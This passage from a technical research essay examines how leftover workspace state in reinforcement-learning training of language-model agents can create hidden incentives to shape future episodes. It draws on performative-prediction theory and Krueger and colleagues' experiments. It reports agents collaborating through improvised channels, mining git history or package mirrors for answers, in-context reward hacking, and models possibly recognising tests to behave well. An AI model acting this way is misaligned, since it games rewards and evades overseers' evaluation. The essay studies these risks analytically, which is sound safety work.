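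The formula can also reinforce damage. Suppose one of the eight agents damages the workspace, lowering its own score from 0.5 to 0.4 and every other agent's score from 0.5 to 0.2. Its advantage would be +0.175, so training would reinforce the damage. This example is hypothetical, but it is a good reason to keep simultaneous attempts separate. Giving all eight attempts the group's total reward would not teach cooperation either, because each attempt's reward would equal the mean and its advantage would be zero. To credit agents for building a helpful cache, the algorithm would have to compare their group with groups whose workspaces contained no cache.

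Dividing by the standard deviation changes the size of these numbers. If the expected rewards were the exact scores, the builder's advantage would be about −2.65 in both the shared and the separate case, because one low score among eight otherwise equal scores always gets that value. In separate workspaces, lowering the builder's reward by 0.001 would therefore produce the same penalty as lowering it by 0.1. Real attempts often either pass or fail, and that randomness would weaken the effect. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that the division gives extra weight to questions on which the answers vary little in correctness. Some researchers have proposed removing it, though this would give less weight to questions that only a few attempts answered correctly.

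If all eight attempts start with a cache inherited from an earlier group and benefit equally, each scores 0.8 against a mean of 0.8, so the bonus has no effect on the update. If only four start with it, those four get +0.15 and the other four get −0.15, regardless of what they did. These errors average out over many groups, provided that sandboxes are assigned independently of the agents' actions.

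### What published training methods allow

Training methods described in publications from 2025 and 2026 mostly use separate scores and group baselines. *DeepSeek-V4* reports training specialist models with GRPO, then merging more than ten of them into one by on-policy distillation. In this method, a model generates text and learns to match the specialists' output probabilities on it. The merging stage uses no task reward, so it cannot credit a cache for a later gain, though it can copy a behavior that a specialist has already learned.

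*A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) reports that the Chinese lab Moonshot used a plain group mean as the baseline for Kimi K1.5 and Kimi K2, and finds that this baseline introduces some bias into Kimi's objective. Inherited bonuses cancel exactly under the basic policy gradient, but may cancel only approximately under Kimi's objective or when GRPO clips large updates. Neither the objective nor the clipping has any obvious tendency to favour building for later.

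Yan and colleagues describe an Amazon system that also uses GRPO and gives each attempt its own reward. The learner updates the model from completed groups while other attempts are still running, so slightly different versions of the policy could encounter the same leftover state on a shared service.

In all these systems, an agent can earn credit for building something that helps it within the same episode. None of the descriptions mentions a return that spans several attempts. *Are AIs more likely to pursue on-episode or beyond-episode* discusses future training in which several copies of a model work on one codebase, and predicts that developers will calculate reward for each subtask because this gives less noisy feedback. Helping another copy would then lower an agent's own score, and training would select against it. The post adds that current training seems to exert little pressure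 of this sort, since episodes rarely interact. If so, current training largely doesn't test any inclination a model already has to help later episodes, but training with interacting episodes and separate scores would penalise acting on it.

Standard GRPO does not use a value function, as *DAPO* notes, so it cannot produce the extra credit at time limits or the errors from averaging over old policies. Both remain possible in methods that learn value functions, including PPO, from which GRPO derives.

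Mild outer loops, by contrast, are common. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents* (2026) describes training travel-planning agents with GRPO in groups of eight, going through about 1,000 tasks five times, and then choosing the model that did best on 180 validation tasks. If leftovers survived between passes, repeating the tasks would create several chances for a leftover to be present when the task that produced it came up again. Choosing the model by validation score would favour builders only if their leftovers also reached the validation tasks. Developers' decisions about which models to keep and which training recipes to repeat form a slower outer loop that is much harder to describe in a formula.

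The case with the strongest evidence of carry-over is also the one with the least public information. OpenAI reports that in rare cases agents learned to use improvised channels to collaborate, and that training then reinforced this behaviour. It believes the behaviour began as a generalisation from training with an official tool for communication between agents. In its account of the behaviour, OpenAI does not name the learning algorithm or the baseline, or explain how collaborating agents share reward. Those details matter because they affect whether an agent gains credit by collaborating. An agent that posts a request and receives an answer before its episode ends can earn credit under any of the methods above. However, an agent that posts an answer for others would lose credit by doing so if it shared a group baseline with them.

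## Leftover state the policy caused and leftover state it did not

An inherited cache may come from an earlier version of the policy or from the engineers who built the sandbox. Either way, a bonus that the agent gets whatever it does cancels out on average under the basic policy-gradient update. Over a whole training run, though, the origin matters a great deal, because every update can change what later episodes start with if the policy left the cache. Updates have no effect on how many caches later agents find if engineers left them.

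### A definition by intervention

Leftover state is policy-shaped if the next episode would start from a different state had the policy acted differently in earlier episodes. Otherwise, it is policy-independent. This test compares two imagined training runs with the same tasks, machines and other users, which differ only in what the policy did.

Looking at a file is not enough to classify it. A log that the training software writes after every episode is policy-independent if it would be identical whatever the agent did. A builder's answer file that agents can delete is a mixed case, because the policy did not create it but does affect whether it still exists.

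Research on performative prediction, which studies models that change what they predict, uses the same idea. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, give the example of a bank whose model rates a loan applicant as risky. The bank then charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. They write D(θ) for the data distribution that results from intervening to set the model's parameters to θ. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) describes how hospital data can change both because of a model and independently of it. An ageing population alters the data whichever model the hospital uses, but a model that predicts readmissions can prompt preventive care and so change the outcomes it predicts.

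### Three forms of the starting distribution

Let μₖ be the distribution from which episode k draws its starting state. With perfect resets and nothing else changing, it is fixed:

μₖ = μ.

If package versions change or strangers' jobs fill a disk, the distribution drifts for outside reasons:

μₖ = Pₖ.

Here Pₖ varies over time but would have followed the same course under any policy. With policy-shaped leftovers, the distribution depends on the versions of the policy that ran the earlier episodes:

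μₖ = D(π₁, …, πₖ₋₁).

Real systems usually combine these. Lee and Zrnic (2026), in *Partially Performative Prediction*, model the data as a weighted mixture of a part that the current model causes and a part that it does not. The corresponding formula for sandboxes is

μₖ = (1 − α)·D(π₁, …, πₖ₋₁) + α·Pₖ.

If nine episodes in ten start in a new sandbox and one in ten starts in a recycled one, α is 0.9.

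Perdomo and colleagues' original theory assumes that deploying the same model at two different times produces the same data, so older models leave no trace. This assumption is a poor fit for a folder whose files persist between episodes. *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World* (Brown, Hod and Kalemaj, 2020) lets the next distribution depend on the previous one as well as on the current model. In one example, a fixed share of the old distribution survives each round. Similarly, if a cleanup deleted a random tenth of a workspace's files after every episode, it would take 22 episodes for less than a tenth of one agent's files to remain.

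### Hard cases

A disk filled by other people's jobs is policy-independent, however badly it disrupts an attempt. But if parallel attempts by the same policy filled the disk, its state is policy-shaped, because a policy that wrote fewer temporary files would have left more room.

Answers left by whoever built the environment normally don't depend on the policy. An exception can arise when agents build the environment, as Huang and colleagues at DeepSeek sometimes have them do. If the builder is an earlier version of the model in training, the answers it leaves depend on the policy through a slower feedback loop. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reports that some of DeepSeek's agents extracted answers from a package mirror. A mirror could in principle hold both packages published years ago, which don't depend on the policy, and files uploaded by agents, which do.

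Files from an earlier model are harder to classify because the label depends on which policy and which period it refers to. Suppose model B finds notes that model A left in a shared package registry like OpenAI's. If A's training is over, nothing B does can change what A wrote, so the notes are policy-independent for B's training run. But if B started from A's weights and the developers plan to train model C from B, the series forms a longer loop in which the notes are policy-shaped.

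Files that the same policy left an hour ago are policy-shaped, even if its weights have changed many times since.

A policy can also cause leftover state that is only a nuisance. Suppose agents start test servers and never stop them, which slows down every later episode. The slowdown is policy-shaped, because agents that stopped their servers would have left a faster machine. It is also an example of auto-induced distributional shift, Krueger and colleagues' term for a change in a learner's inputs caused by its own behaviour. Neither term implies that the learner benefits from the change or intended it.

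Even cleanup can make the starting state depend on the policy. In some of Beechey and colleagues' phone tasks, the agent must restore a neutral state during a teardown phase, for example by deleting a file it created. The agents got better at this during training, so the policy's skill at cleanup would partly determine how clean the phone was at the start of a later episode.

### Noise, shortcuts and feedback loops

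Leftover state that the policy did not cause does harm in two main ways. It adds noise, since an attempt that starts with a full disk may fail even if the model acts correctly. It can also offer shortcuts, which teach the model to search for leftovers. The *Arctic-SWE* agents, for example, learned to look for the correct repair in the git history. Their searching did not add answers to the containers, so engineers would have to remove the source of the problem only once.

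Leftover state that the policy caused can do both of these things, and only this kind can create a feedback loop in which the policy changes its own future tasks. Partly finished repairs make later attempts easier, so the success rate can rise without any improvement in skill. Broken installations make later attempts fail more often and provide less useful training data. The two kinds of leftover may also interact, because a model that has learned to search because of what the builders left is more likely to find what earlier agents left.

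*Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, describes this kind of loop as two repeating steps: developers optimise a model, and deploying it shifts the data. Perdomo and colleagues work out when repeated retraining settles down. They assume that each new model is the best possible one for the data its predecessor produced. Retraining then converges if

ε < c/β,

where ε measures how strongly the data respond to a change in the model, c is the minimum curvature of the loss (the error that training minimises), and β limits how fast the gradient of the loss can change. If the data respond too strongly, retraining may never settle. In one of their examples, the outcome is 1 whenever the model predicts less than one half and 0 otherwise, so successive models predict 1, 0, 1, 0 without end. Something similar could happen with notes that last for only one episode. Agents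 that find notes don't bother to write any, so the next agents find none and start writing again.

Leftovers that last longer can make a loop less stable. Brown and colleagues give an example in which the next outcome is

1 + ε·(last outcome) + ε·(prediction),

and retraining sets each prediction equal to the last outcome. The gap between successive predictions is then multiplied by 2ε in each round. With ε = 0.6, the gaps grow by a fifth every time. Without the term for the last outcome, they would shrink by two fifths and the process would settle.

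Retraining can settle on a model that does not have the lowest possible error. In a version of an example from Perdomo and colleagues, a model predicts that the chance of heads is 0.5 + θ, and its prediction makes the true chance 0.7 + 0.2θ. Retraining settles at θ = 0.25, where both are 0.75. A learner that allowed for its own influence would choose θ = 1/3. It would predict 0.83 when the true chance was 0.77, but by making heads more likely it would reduce its average squared error from 0.188 to 0.183. Retraining misses this option because it ignores the model's effect on later data, just as the ordinary policy-gradient update leaves out the ∇μ sum.

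Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, prove a more general result, in which the data can depend in any way on the whole history of models. The result covers "no-regret" algorithms, whose average loss on the data that actually arose eventually comes close to that of the best single model in hindsight. That single model might have produced quite different data, however, and Farina and Perdomo point to earlier work in which the stable solution was the worst one available. Their guarantees for gradient descent also require a convex loss, which neural-network policies don't have. The theory therefore helps explain how loops behave, but it doesn't guarantee a good outcome for a training run in which leftovers accumulate.

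### Tests that separate them

It is hard to tell from ordinary training logs whether the policy or its leftover state caused an effect, because the two change together. Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang (2022), in *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions*, describe the same difficulty for predictive models. A prediction is usually a fixed function of the inputs, so its effect on the outcome can be impossible to separate from the effect of the inputs. One solution is to randomise the predictions and record them. For agents, this means assigning attempts to workspaces at random and recording which agent wrote each file. Freezing the weights during the test also keeps the effects of learning separate from those of carry-over.

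#### Fresh and used sandboxes

The simplest test for leftover state is to run the same tasks in fresh and used sandboxes. Software engineers have a similar method for order-dependent tests, whose results depend on which tests ran before them. *Detecting and Evaluating Order-Dependent Flaky Tests in JavaScript* (Hashemi, Tahir and colleagues, 2025) explains the standard terms. A "victim" passes alone but fails after a "polluter" has altered some shared state. A "brittle" test fails alone but passes after a "state-setter" has set up the state it needs. An agent that succeeds only because an earlier agent left a file resembles a brittle test.

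A third run can help confirm the cause. *On the Use of Mutation in Injecting Test Order-Dependency* (2021) also defines a "cleaner", which restores the shared state when it runs between the polluter and the victim. If a task succeeds in a fresh sandbox, fails in a used one and succeeds again after engineers delete a particular folder, that folder very likely caused the failure.

A difference between fresh and used sandboxes shows that something carried over, but not whether the policy caused it. The comparison also can't reveal anything that was in the template from the start, because both sandboxes contain it. Every fresh *Arctic-SWE* container held the git history, so engineers could have detected the history's effect only by comparing against a template without it.

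#### Shuffled tasks

Shuffling the order of the tasks shows whether an attempt's result depends on what came before it. *Test Flakiness' Causes, Detection, Impact and Responses*, a 2022 review, describes a tool that can reverse the order of tests, shuffle it, try many short sequences, or try only sequences whose tests share data. Reversal is a quick first step because, across the original and reversed orders, each task runs both before and after every other task.

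Distinguishing order effects from chance requires repeated runs. *Do Automatic Test Generation Tools Generate Flaky Tests?* (2023) reports running every test 100 times in the same order and 100 times in random orders. Hashemi and colleagues ran up to ten orders at each level of their test suites, ten times each, and found 55 order-dependent tests in 10 of 81 projects. Shared files caused 13 of these, and shared mocking state (the settings of stand-ins that tests use in place of real components) caused the other 42.

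All 55 tests failed in every rerun of the order that exposed them. Requiring failure in every rerun is too strict for language-model agents, which can act differently each time they meet the same state, so engineers have to compare success rates instead. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) suggests using the turning point test to distinguish randomness from changing state. The test counts the peaks and troughs in a series of results. If the results are independent, about two thirds of the points between the first and the last should be peaks or troughs. The test works better for running times than for passes and failures, because a series with only two possible values has too many ties.

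#### Swapped leftovers

Engineers can separate the policy's own leftovers from the rest by running it in a workspace that another policy has used. This test can be modeled on Perdomo and colleagues' "decoupled performative risk", which measures how well one model does on data that a different model produced. Let S(A, B) be policy A's success rate in workspaces that policy B has used. If S(A, A) differs from S(A, B), and the workspaces' histories otherwise match, the difference comes from what the two policies did there.

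#### Marked files and forced behaviour

Engineers can also plant a file containing a random string that appears nowhere else. If the string turns up in a supposedly fresh sandbox, either the reset failed or the file reached the sandbox through a shared service. If the file contains a distinctive wrong answer and an agent submits it, the agent almost certainly used the file. Submitting a planted correct answer would be weaker evidence, because a capable agent might have found that answer unaided.

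A file planted by engineers is policy-independent. It can show that a route exists and that agents will use it, but not that the policy produces leftovers. To test that, engineers have to intervene on the agents' behaviour. Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues (2024) developed a method that could be adapted in *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future*. They replaced a model's predictions with a fixed pattern for one block of time, reversed the pattern in the next, and checked whether the incoming data changed in response. Engineers could similarly require agents to leave their files in one block of episodes and delete them in the next. If later success rates rise and fall with the schedule, the agents' behaviour is probably the cause.

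In Gower-Winter and colleagues' simulations, longer blocks made real effects easier to detect, but drift from outside sources could hide them. The method also falsely detected an effect in up to 20% of runs where none existed. Gower-Winter and colleagues consider this rate low, but with so many false positives, a detection would not by itself justify halting an expensive training run.

### An illustrative calculation

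Suppose policy A, with its weights frozen, attempts the same set of tasks under three conditions. The figures are invented.

| Starting workspace | Policy A's success rate |
|---|---|
| Fresh | 50% |
| Previously used by policy B | 55% |
| Previously used by policy A | 70% |

The simplest reading is that leftovers in general add 5 percentage points (55 − 50), and A's own leftovers add another 15 (70 − 55). B's files depend on B's policy but not on A's, so the 5 points measure what A gains from leftovers it did not cause.

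To have an 80% chance of detecting the 5-point difference at the usual 5% significance level, engineers would need about 1,560 attempts under each condition, compared with about 160 for the 15-point difference. These figures assume that attempts are independent. A thousand attempts in ten shared workspaces would provide much less evidence than a thousand in separate ones.

The 15 points may arise because A leaves work that would help any policy, or because it leaves notes in a format that only A uses well. Running B in A's workspaces would help to tell these apart. If B also starts from 50% in fresh sandboxes, a score of 70% in A's workspaces would mean the leftovers are useful in general, while a score of only 55% would mean they suit A in particular.

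Differences in the workspaces' histories could also produce the gap. A's workspaces might be older, or might have hosted the same tasks that A now faces while B's hosted others. Both sets should have hosted the same earlier tasks over the same number of episodes, and the attempts should run at the same time in case an outside service changes. Engineers should also count workspaces that crash, because dropping them would make the leftovers look more helpful than they are. If A is more capable than B, it will tend to leave better work. The 15-point gap would still come from A's behaviour, but it would not show that A has any special tendency to leave things for later.

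The 50% baseline can be wrong too. A policy that trained among its own leftovers may have lost some of its ability to work without them. Subtracting the baseline would then count that lost ability as a benefit of the leftovers. If A's notes are also stored in a registry that fresh sandboxes can reach, the supposedly clean condition includes some carry-over, which makes the measured benefit too small.

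Averages can hide effects that point in opposite directions. A gain of 5 points over 100 tasks could mean that leftover state turned 12 failures into successes and 7 successes into failures. Results for individual tasks would show this if each task had enough attempts.

Even a well-controlled gain of 15 points would show only that A benefits from what A leaves behind. The leftovers could be a by-product of work that increased reward within the episode. To test whether a learner would give up reward now to gain more in a later episode, researchers need a task in which leaving something behind reduces reward immediately and increases it only later.

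## Experiments on hidden incentives to change future inputs

Krueger and colleagues built two such tasks to test which learning algorithms sacrifice present reward for later reward when their designers want them to consider only present reward. Both tasks are small enough to check by hand.

In both tasks the later payoff comes from auto-induced distributional shift, the change that a learner's outputs cause in its own later inputs. Such a shift can be welcome, as when a crash-prediction system's warnings make drivers brake in time. It is unwelcome when a news recommender drives away readers whose clicks are hard to predict, because its accuracy then rises without the improvement in prediction that its designers wanted.

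Krueger, Maharaj and colleagues presented the idea in a 2019 workshop paper, *Misleading meta-objectives and hidden incentives for distributional shift*, with one simple test environment. The 2020 paper added more precise definitions and a simulated recommender system.

### Present, revealed and pursued

An incentive for a behaviour is present if the behaviour would improve performance, and absent otherwise. A present incentive is revealed to a learner if the learner, given enough capacity and training, would learn the behaviour more often than chance. Otherwise it is hidden. A learner pursues an incentive if it performs the behaviour, and eschews it otherwise.

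The recommender has an incentive to drive readers away whenever some readers are easier to predict than others. This incentive may be hidden from a learner whose updates respond only to the current reader's click, but a selection process that compares recommenders after many readers have come and gone could reveal it. Even then, the recommender might not act on it, perhaps because it can't learn which articles repel which readers, or because it gains more by improving its predictions.

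A learner may ignore an incentive only because the behaviour is too difficult to learn, which makes experiments hard to interpret. Krueger and colleagues therefore made their tasks trivially easy. They call these tasks unit tests, after the small checks programmers write for single pieces of code. A learner passes if it ignores the later reward.

Hiding an incentive does not prohibit the behaviour, so a recommender with no incentive to change readers' tastes may still change them by accident. The researchers often prefer this to rewarding the recommender for keeping tastes fixed, because that reward would give it a reason to resist changes caused by good arguments or new evidence.

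### The prediction test

In the supervised test, the learner receives no inputs and predicts two numbers at every step. Its loss is the squared error. The second target, y₂, always comes from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. The first target, y₁, comes from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance s·σ², where s is an unseen state equal to 0 or 1. When s = 0, y₁ is exactly 0 and therefore easy to predict. The next state is 0 if the learner's current prediction for y₂ is above 0.5, and 1 otherwise. (The paper's introduction labels the two targets the other way round; this is the order in its formal description.)

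Both targets average 0, so predicting 0 for each gives the lowest expected error now. Predicting just over 0.5 for y₂ adds about 0.25 to the expected squared error but removes σ² from the error at the next step. A learner that minimized total error across steps would therefore make this prediction whenever σ² was above 0.25.

The learner consists only of its two predictions, which gradient descent adjusts to reduce the current error. The further its prediction for y₂ rises above 0.5, the worse it fails the test.

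### A prisoner's dilemma against one's past self

In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do worse if both defect than if both cooperate. The reinforcement-learning test has only one player. In each round the agent cooperates or defects, and its opponent's move is whatever the agent itself did in the previous round. The rewards are:

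| Agent's previous action | Defect now | Cooperate now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 1/2 | 0 |

Defecting gives 1/2 more reward than cooperating in either row. But an agent that always defects stays in the top-left cell and averages −1/2, while one that always cooperates stays in the bottom-right cell and averages 0. Cooperating lowers the current round's reward by 1/2 and raises the next round's by 1, so an agent that cooperates in a fraction p of rounds averages (p − 1)/2.

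The previous action works like a leftover file that the agent can benefit from but can't see. A single weight sets the policy's probability of defecting. The agent learns with REINFORCE, the basic policy-gradient method, with the discount factor γ set to 0 so that each action gets credit only for the reward in its own round. As the earlier derivation for inherited bonuses implies, the benefit of past cooperation cancels on average, and the update favours defection.

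Defection is therefore the intended behaviour, despite its name, and an agent that mostly cooperates has failed. Krueger and colleagues also describe versions in which cooperating leaves the immediate reward unchanged or even increases it. These serve as baselines, because a learner may sometimes cooperate through chance or poor optimisation rather than a bias towards later reward.

### Adding selection

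Without a selection process, learners almost never pursued the later payoff in either test. The researchers then added population-based training, in which one cycle has four steps:

1. Each learner trains for T steps in its own copy of the environment. T is called the interval.
2. The procedure ranks the learners by their reward (or negative loss) on the last step of the interval.
3. It overwrites the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%, including both their weights and their training settings.
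4. It randomly changes the training settings, here the learning rate, but leaves the weights alone.

With this outer loop, learners often failed both tests, even though the rewards had not changed. In the prisoner's dilemma, the researchers tried populations of 10, 100 and 1,000, and learners failed only when the population was large enough and the interval was short. A large population is more likely to contain an unusual learner that cooperates a lot, and a short interval gives the procedure more chances to copy it.

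Population-based training is an unusually strong outer loop because it copies weights directly, many times in a run. Many other outer loops choose only training settings and leave the weights to ordinary learning. The experiments therefore provide little evidence about how often weaker selection, such as choosing one checkpoint at the end, would have the same effect.

### Two explanations and their controls

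Krueger and colleagues propose two ways in which selection could have favoured cooperation. The first is that, over an interval of several steps, a learner that cooperates early does better on the last step, so the ranking covers a longer period than any single weight update. But this can't explain why some learners also failed when T was 1. The second proposal is the correlation described earlier between a learner's policy and the state it inherits.

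They illustrate the case of T = 1 with five agents that all cooperate and earn 0, with no learning apart from the copying. If agent A switches to defecting, it earns 1/2, ranks first, and replaces a cooperator, B. In the next round B defects for the first time and earns 1/2, while A inherits its own defection and earns −1/2. B then replaces A, which changes nothing, since both defect. They stop there and say the cycle repeats, but the payoff table suggests otherwise. In the following round A and B both inherit a defection and earn −1/2, while the three cooperators earn 0, so copying turns both defectors back into cooperators over the next few rounds.

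To test the proposals separately, the researchers ran two other algorithms, each with just one of the suspected properties.

The algorithm with the longer time-scale used REINFORCE as the outer loop, adjusting the weights to raise the total reward over the last T steps. Agents cooperated only when T was greater than 1. The reward structure explains this. Compared with defecting throughout, cooperating for all T steps loses T/2 in reward and gains T − 1, because the benefit of the last act of cooperation comes only after the interval ends. The net gain is −1/2 for one step, zero for two and positive for anything longer.

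Q-learning was the algorithm that could exploit the correlation. It had no outer loop, γ was again set to 0, and it chose its action at random in 10% of rounds. In 3 of 5 runs, the agent went on cooperating about 80–90% of the time. Of 30 runs, including those five, 10 failed. The researchers still saw cooperation when they ran the experiment for 50,000 steps instead of 3,000, but they had no proof that it would last indefinitely.

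In the failed runs, the average rewards the agent had recorded for the two actions both stayed near −0.07. By the formula above, an agent with that average reward cooperates in 86% of rounds, which fits the observed range. The two averages stay close because of a repeating cycle. While the agent mostly cooperates, its occasional random defections earn 1/2, which raises the average for defecting until it exceeds the average for cooperating. The agent then defects several times in a row, but only the first defection earns 1/2 and the rest earn −1/2, so the average for defecting falls and the agent returns to cooperating.

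To produce these failures, the researchers gave the agent an artificial memory of defecting and earning −1/2, and set its first inherited state to "cooperated". Without a contrived start like this, the agent always learned to defect. The Q-learning runs therefore show that an algorithm with no outer loop and no credit for later rewards can fail, but the rate of 10 in 30 is not an estimate of how often one would fail in practice. Similarly, the two controls show that either property can produce cooperation on its own, but they don't measure how much each contributed under population-based training with longer intervals.

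### Context swapping

The proposed remedy, context swapping, separates learners from the consequences of their own actions:

1. The experimenter creates as many copies of the environment as there are learners, and puts one learner in each.
2. Every learner observes, acts and receives a reward.
3. All the learners then move to another copy in a fixed rotation, leaving behind whatever state they produced.
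4. If there are more learners than steps in the interval, no learner returns to a copy before the next round of selection.

In the prisoner's dilemma, a learner that cooperates still loses 1/2, but the extra reward of 1 now goes to the next learner to arrive, a rival in the ranking.

Context swapping brought the results of both tests down to nearly the level of learners without selection. In the Q-learning experiments, majority cooperation never appeared, though agents in a population of 10 with an interval of one step still cooperated up to 20% of the time. Krueger and colleagues call this interesting but do not explain it. Chance may be part of the reason. A learner's inherited state changes its reward by 1, while its own choice changes it by only 1/2, so in a small population with copying at every step, a cooperator that happened to inherit a good state could easily be copied.

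The method has several weaknesses as a general safeguard. It assumes that the copies of the environment can't affect one another, which isn't true of separate sandboxes that share a package registry. It also assumes that the copies are similar enough for a learner to move between them without relearning the task. And it can defeat the purpose of a persistent workspace.

A more basic problem is that the rival may be the same policy. Population-based training fills the population with copies, so a learner's successor in an environment may be a copy of itself. In the usual training of language-model agents, all the parallel attempts at a task run nearly the same policy. Swapping their sandboxes would add little protection, because each attempt would still get files that the policy had made.

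Language models might also treat a similar successor differently from a stranger. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (ICML 2026) tested language models on cooperation problems and gave them information about how similar the other agent was. This information could induce cooperation, though models differed drastically in their responses. A model told that its successor would reason as it does might therefore leave something useful behind, even though another copy would benefit. The learners in the unit tests could not do this because they had no information about one another.

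### A simulated news recommender

To test whether the results held in a more complicated setting, Krueger and colleagues simulated a news site with ten types of reader and ten types of article. Each reader type has a level of loyalty, which determines how often its members visit, and a level of interest in each type of article.

At each step a reader arrives, and the recommender, a small neural network with one hidden layer of 100 units, predicts which type of article the reader will click. It samples the top article from its predicted probabilities, and the reader then clicks on something according to their interests. After the top article is shown, the reader type's loyalty rises or falls in proportion to its interest in that article, which represents people leaving a site that does not suit them. The reader type's interest in that type of article also grows, which represents the tendency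 of repeated claims to seem more believable.

Every recommender in this simulation changes its readers by design, and the audience typically narrowed to a single type of reader within a few hundred steps. The researchers tested whether selection, which replaced the least accurate recommenders with copies of the most accurate every ten steps, would make these changes larger or faster. They ran 20 trials, each with 20 recommenders, and matched the random seeds of trials with and without selection.

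Recommenders under selection became accurate sooner. Their audience and its interests changed faster, and the interests also changed more overall. When the researchers compared recommenders at the same accuracy, selection was associated with more shift than ordinary training only above 60% accuracy, and with less shift at low accuracy. They conclude that only relatively strong learners can exploit the incentive that selection reveals.

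That conclusion is plausible, but the comparison can't establish it, because high accuracy may be a result of the shift as well as a condition for it. A recommender whose audience has shrunk to one predictable type will be more accurate for that reason alone. A better test would score each recommender on a fixed set of readers and compare that score with the changes the recommender caused on its own site.

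The 60% figure also appears inconsistent with the simulation's published equations, which rescale each reader type's interests to a fixed length before turning them into click probabilities. With ten types of article, this caps the chance of a click on any one type at about 24%, so no recommender could average 60% accuracy. The program presumably made clicks depend more sharply on interests than the published equations do. The comparison between runs may still be sound, but 60% should not serve as a threshold for any real system. The general pattern also held only when the reader types started out about equally common and the audience changed faster than individual interests did.

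The researchers ran context swapping for completeness, expecting it to be unsuitable for this environment, and it failed. With selection, it had no significant effect on the rate or extent of the shift, and without selection it mainly slowed learning. Readers' interests drift in a different direction at each site, so a recommender's predictions may be wrong after it moves to another site. Coding agents' workspaces could diverge in the same way, since two copies of a project may have different files and faults after fifty tasks.

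### From a single weight to a large agent

The unit tests are informative because they are so simple. The learner in the prisoner's dilemma has one weight, and if the incentive is revealed, only that weight has to change. The delayed reward is certain, arrives one step later and is twice as large as the immediate loss. By contrast, a coding agent that leaves a cache may have to build it correctly and put it where a later agent will look, and any benefit may come many episodes later or not at all. The tests therefore can't show how often a large agent would discover such a strategy, even under an algorithm that would reward it.

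A large model might fail a test that a simple learner passes. The simple learner starts with no knowledge of the game, so it can cooperate only through chance or training. A language model is first trained on a large amount of text about cooperation and planning, and might pick up a habit of preparing for the future from it. The tests evaluate learning algorithms, so a pass means that the algorithm does not create this habit, but it might still be slow to remove a habit the model already has.

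People also disagree about what a failure means. *Non-myopia stories* imagines 100 agents that collect stamps. Ordinary learning updates their weights every 10 days, and every 50 days the designers copy the 50 best performers over the 50 worst. The essay argues that the copying selects for agents that maximise stamps over the whole period, cites Krueger and colleagues' experiments as evidence, and extends the argument to engineers who tune training settings. A commenter objects that this would produce an agent that repeats behaviour similar to whatever led to stamps in the past, rather than a stamp maximiser.

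The unit tests support the commenter. A policy that consists of one probability can't plan, represent a future round or want anything, yet under selection it gives up reward now and gets more later. Cooperation in these tests is therefore evidence of selection for a useful habit. To conclude that an agent was planning, a researcher would need other evidence, such as behaviour that adapts when the delayed payoff moves or disappears.

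### The test for language models

*Testing for consequence blindness in LLMs using the HI-ADS*, a post by one of the researchers behind the original tests, proposes using the prisoner's dilemma to test whether language models are consequence-blind, meaning that they don't act to influence their later inputs. Pretraining on existing text should produce such a model, but the post lists reasons why it might not. The model might have developed a goal-directed search process, it might reason that its past and present selves will make the same choice, or it might imitate the far-sighted people in its training text.

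The main difficulty is telling the model what its goal is. If researchers explained the game in a prompt and asked the model to maximise only the current reward, the result might depend heavily on the wording, and a model that cooperated might have misunderstood the request. The author thinks it is more straightforward to fine-tune the model on the game with reinforcement learning that credits only the current round. If the model still cooperated, the author would consider that "fairly strong evidence that the system is malign" and would advise against deploying it until somebody had investigated.

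This seems too strong, because cooperation could persist for another reason. A policy-gradient algorithm has to sample defection to learn that it earns more reward. In the one-weight version, the average update towards defection is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the probability of cooperating. At p = 0.999 the update is about 250 times smaller than at p = 0.5. A model that almost always cooperated at the start could therefore keep cooperating through a long period of fine-tuning, even if it wasn't aiming for future reward. An experimenter could check this by making the model defect in some rounds, or by comparing the game with a version in which cooperating brings no later benefit. If cooperation lasted equally long in both versions, the later benefit would not be sustaining it.

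The post also says that the original paper is probably in the training data, and that the game is so simple that a capable model might recognise the test and behave well for that reason. More elaborate environments might hide the test's purpose. One commenter on the post doubts that anyone can yet distinguish what a model does from what a character it is imitating would do. A reply suggests moving the game far from anything in the training data, perhaps by using an invented language.

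The post only proposes this test and includes no models, prompts or results. Nobody appears to have published results from running it on a language model since, or to have published a replication of the original experiments in 2025 or 2026.

The available language-model studies measure related behavior. Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) ran repeated prisoner's dilemma tournaments with models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic and standard strategies such as tit-for-tat, varying the chance that each match would end. The models were highly competitive and consistently survived. But they played against other players and could value later rounds, so the tournaments measured strategic skill, not whether a model would ignore the future when its training gave no credit for it.

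In *Feedback Loops With Language Models Drive In-Context Reward Hacking*, Pan, Jones and colleagues (2024) study a case closer to auto-induced distributional shift. The models' outputs change the world and so change what the models read next. These loops can lead a model to improve at its apparent objective while causing harmful side effects. This happens while the model is in use, with no weight updates, so training that gives no credit for later rewards would not by itself prevent it.

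A model may also understand a delayed consequence without acting on it. *Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences* (2026) put agents in charge of buying stock for a simulated business, where running short causes customers to leave later. In the untrained model's worst quarter, which lost $13,913, the model misread one onion order, which led to a series of bad decisions over two days. Those decisions left the business 441 kg short and accounted for $4,177 in expected losses from departing customers.

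The researchers then trained the model from saved points late in the quarter. Several continuations started from the same state and faced the same random events, so profit earned before that point did not affect the comparison. Each continuation's result was used to credit all its buying decisions over the 5 to 30 mornings left in the quarter. After four updates, the model's written reasoning recognised the effects of running short in 85.6% of cases, barely up from 84.7%, but the model kept its commitments to protect customers more consistently.

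The experiment does not reveal a hidden incentive in Krueger and colleagues' sense, because the designers wanted the model to look ahead and the whole period lay within one return. It does suggest that asking a language model about later consequences is a poor substitute for observing what it does. The model could already describe most of the effects before training, but it acted on them more reliably once its reward covered the days on which they arrived.

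## Experiments that reward agents across a series of tasks in one workspace

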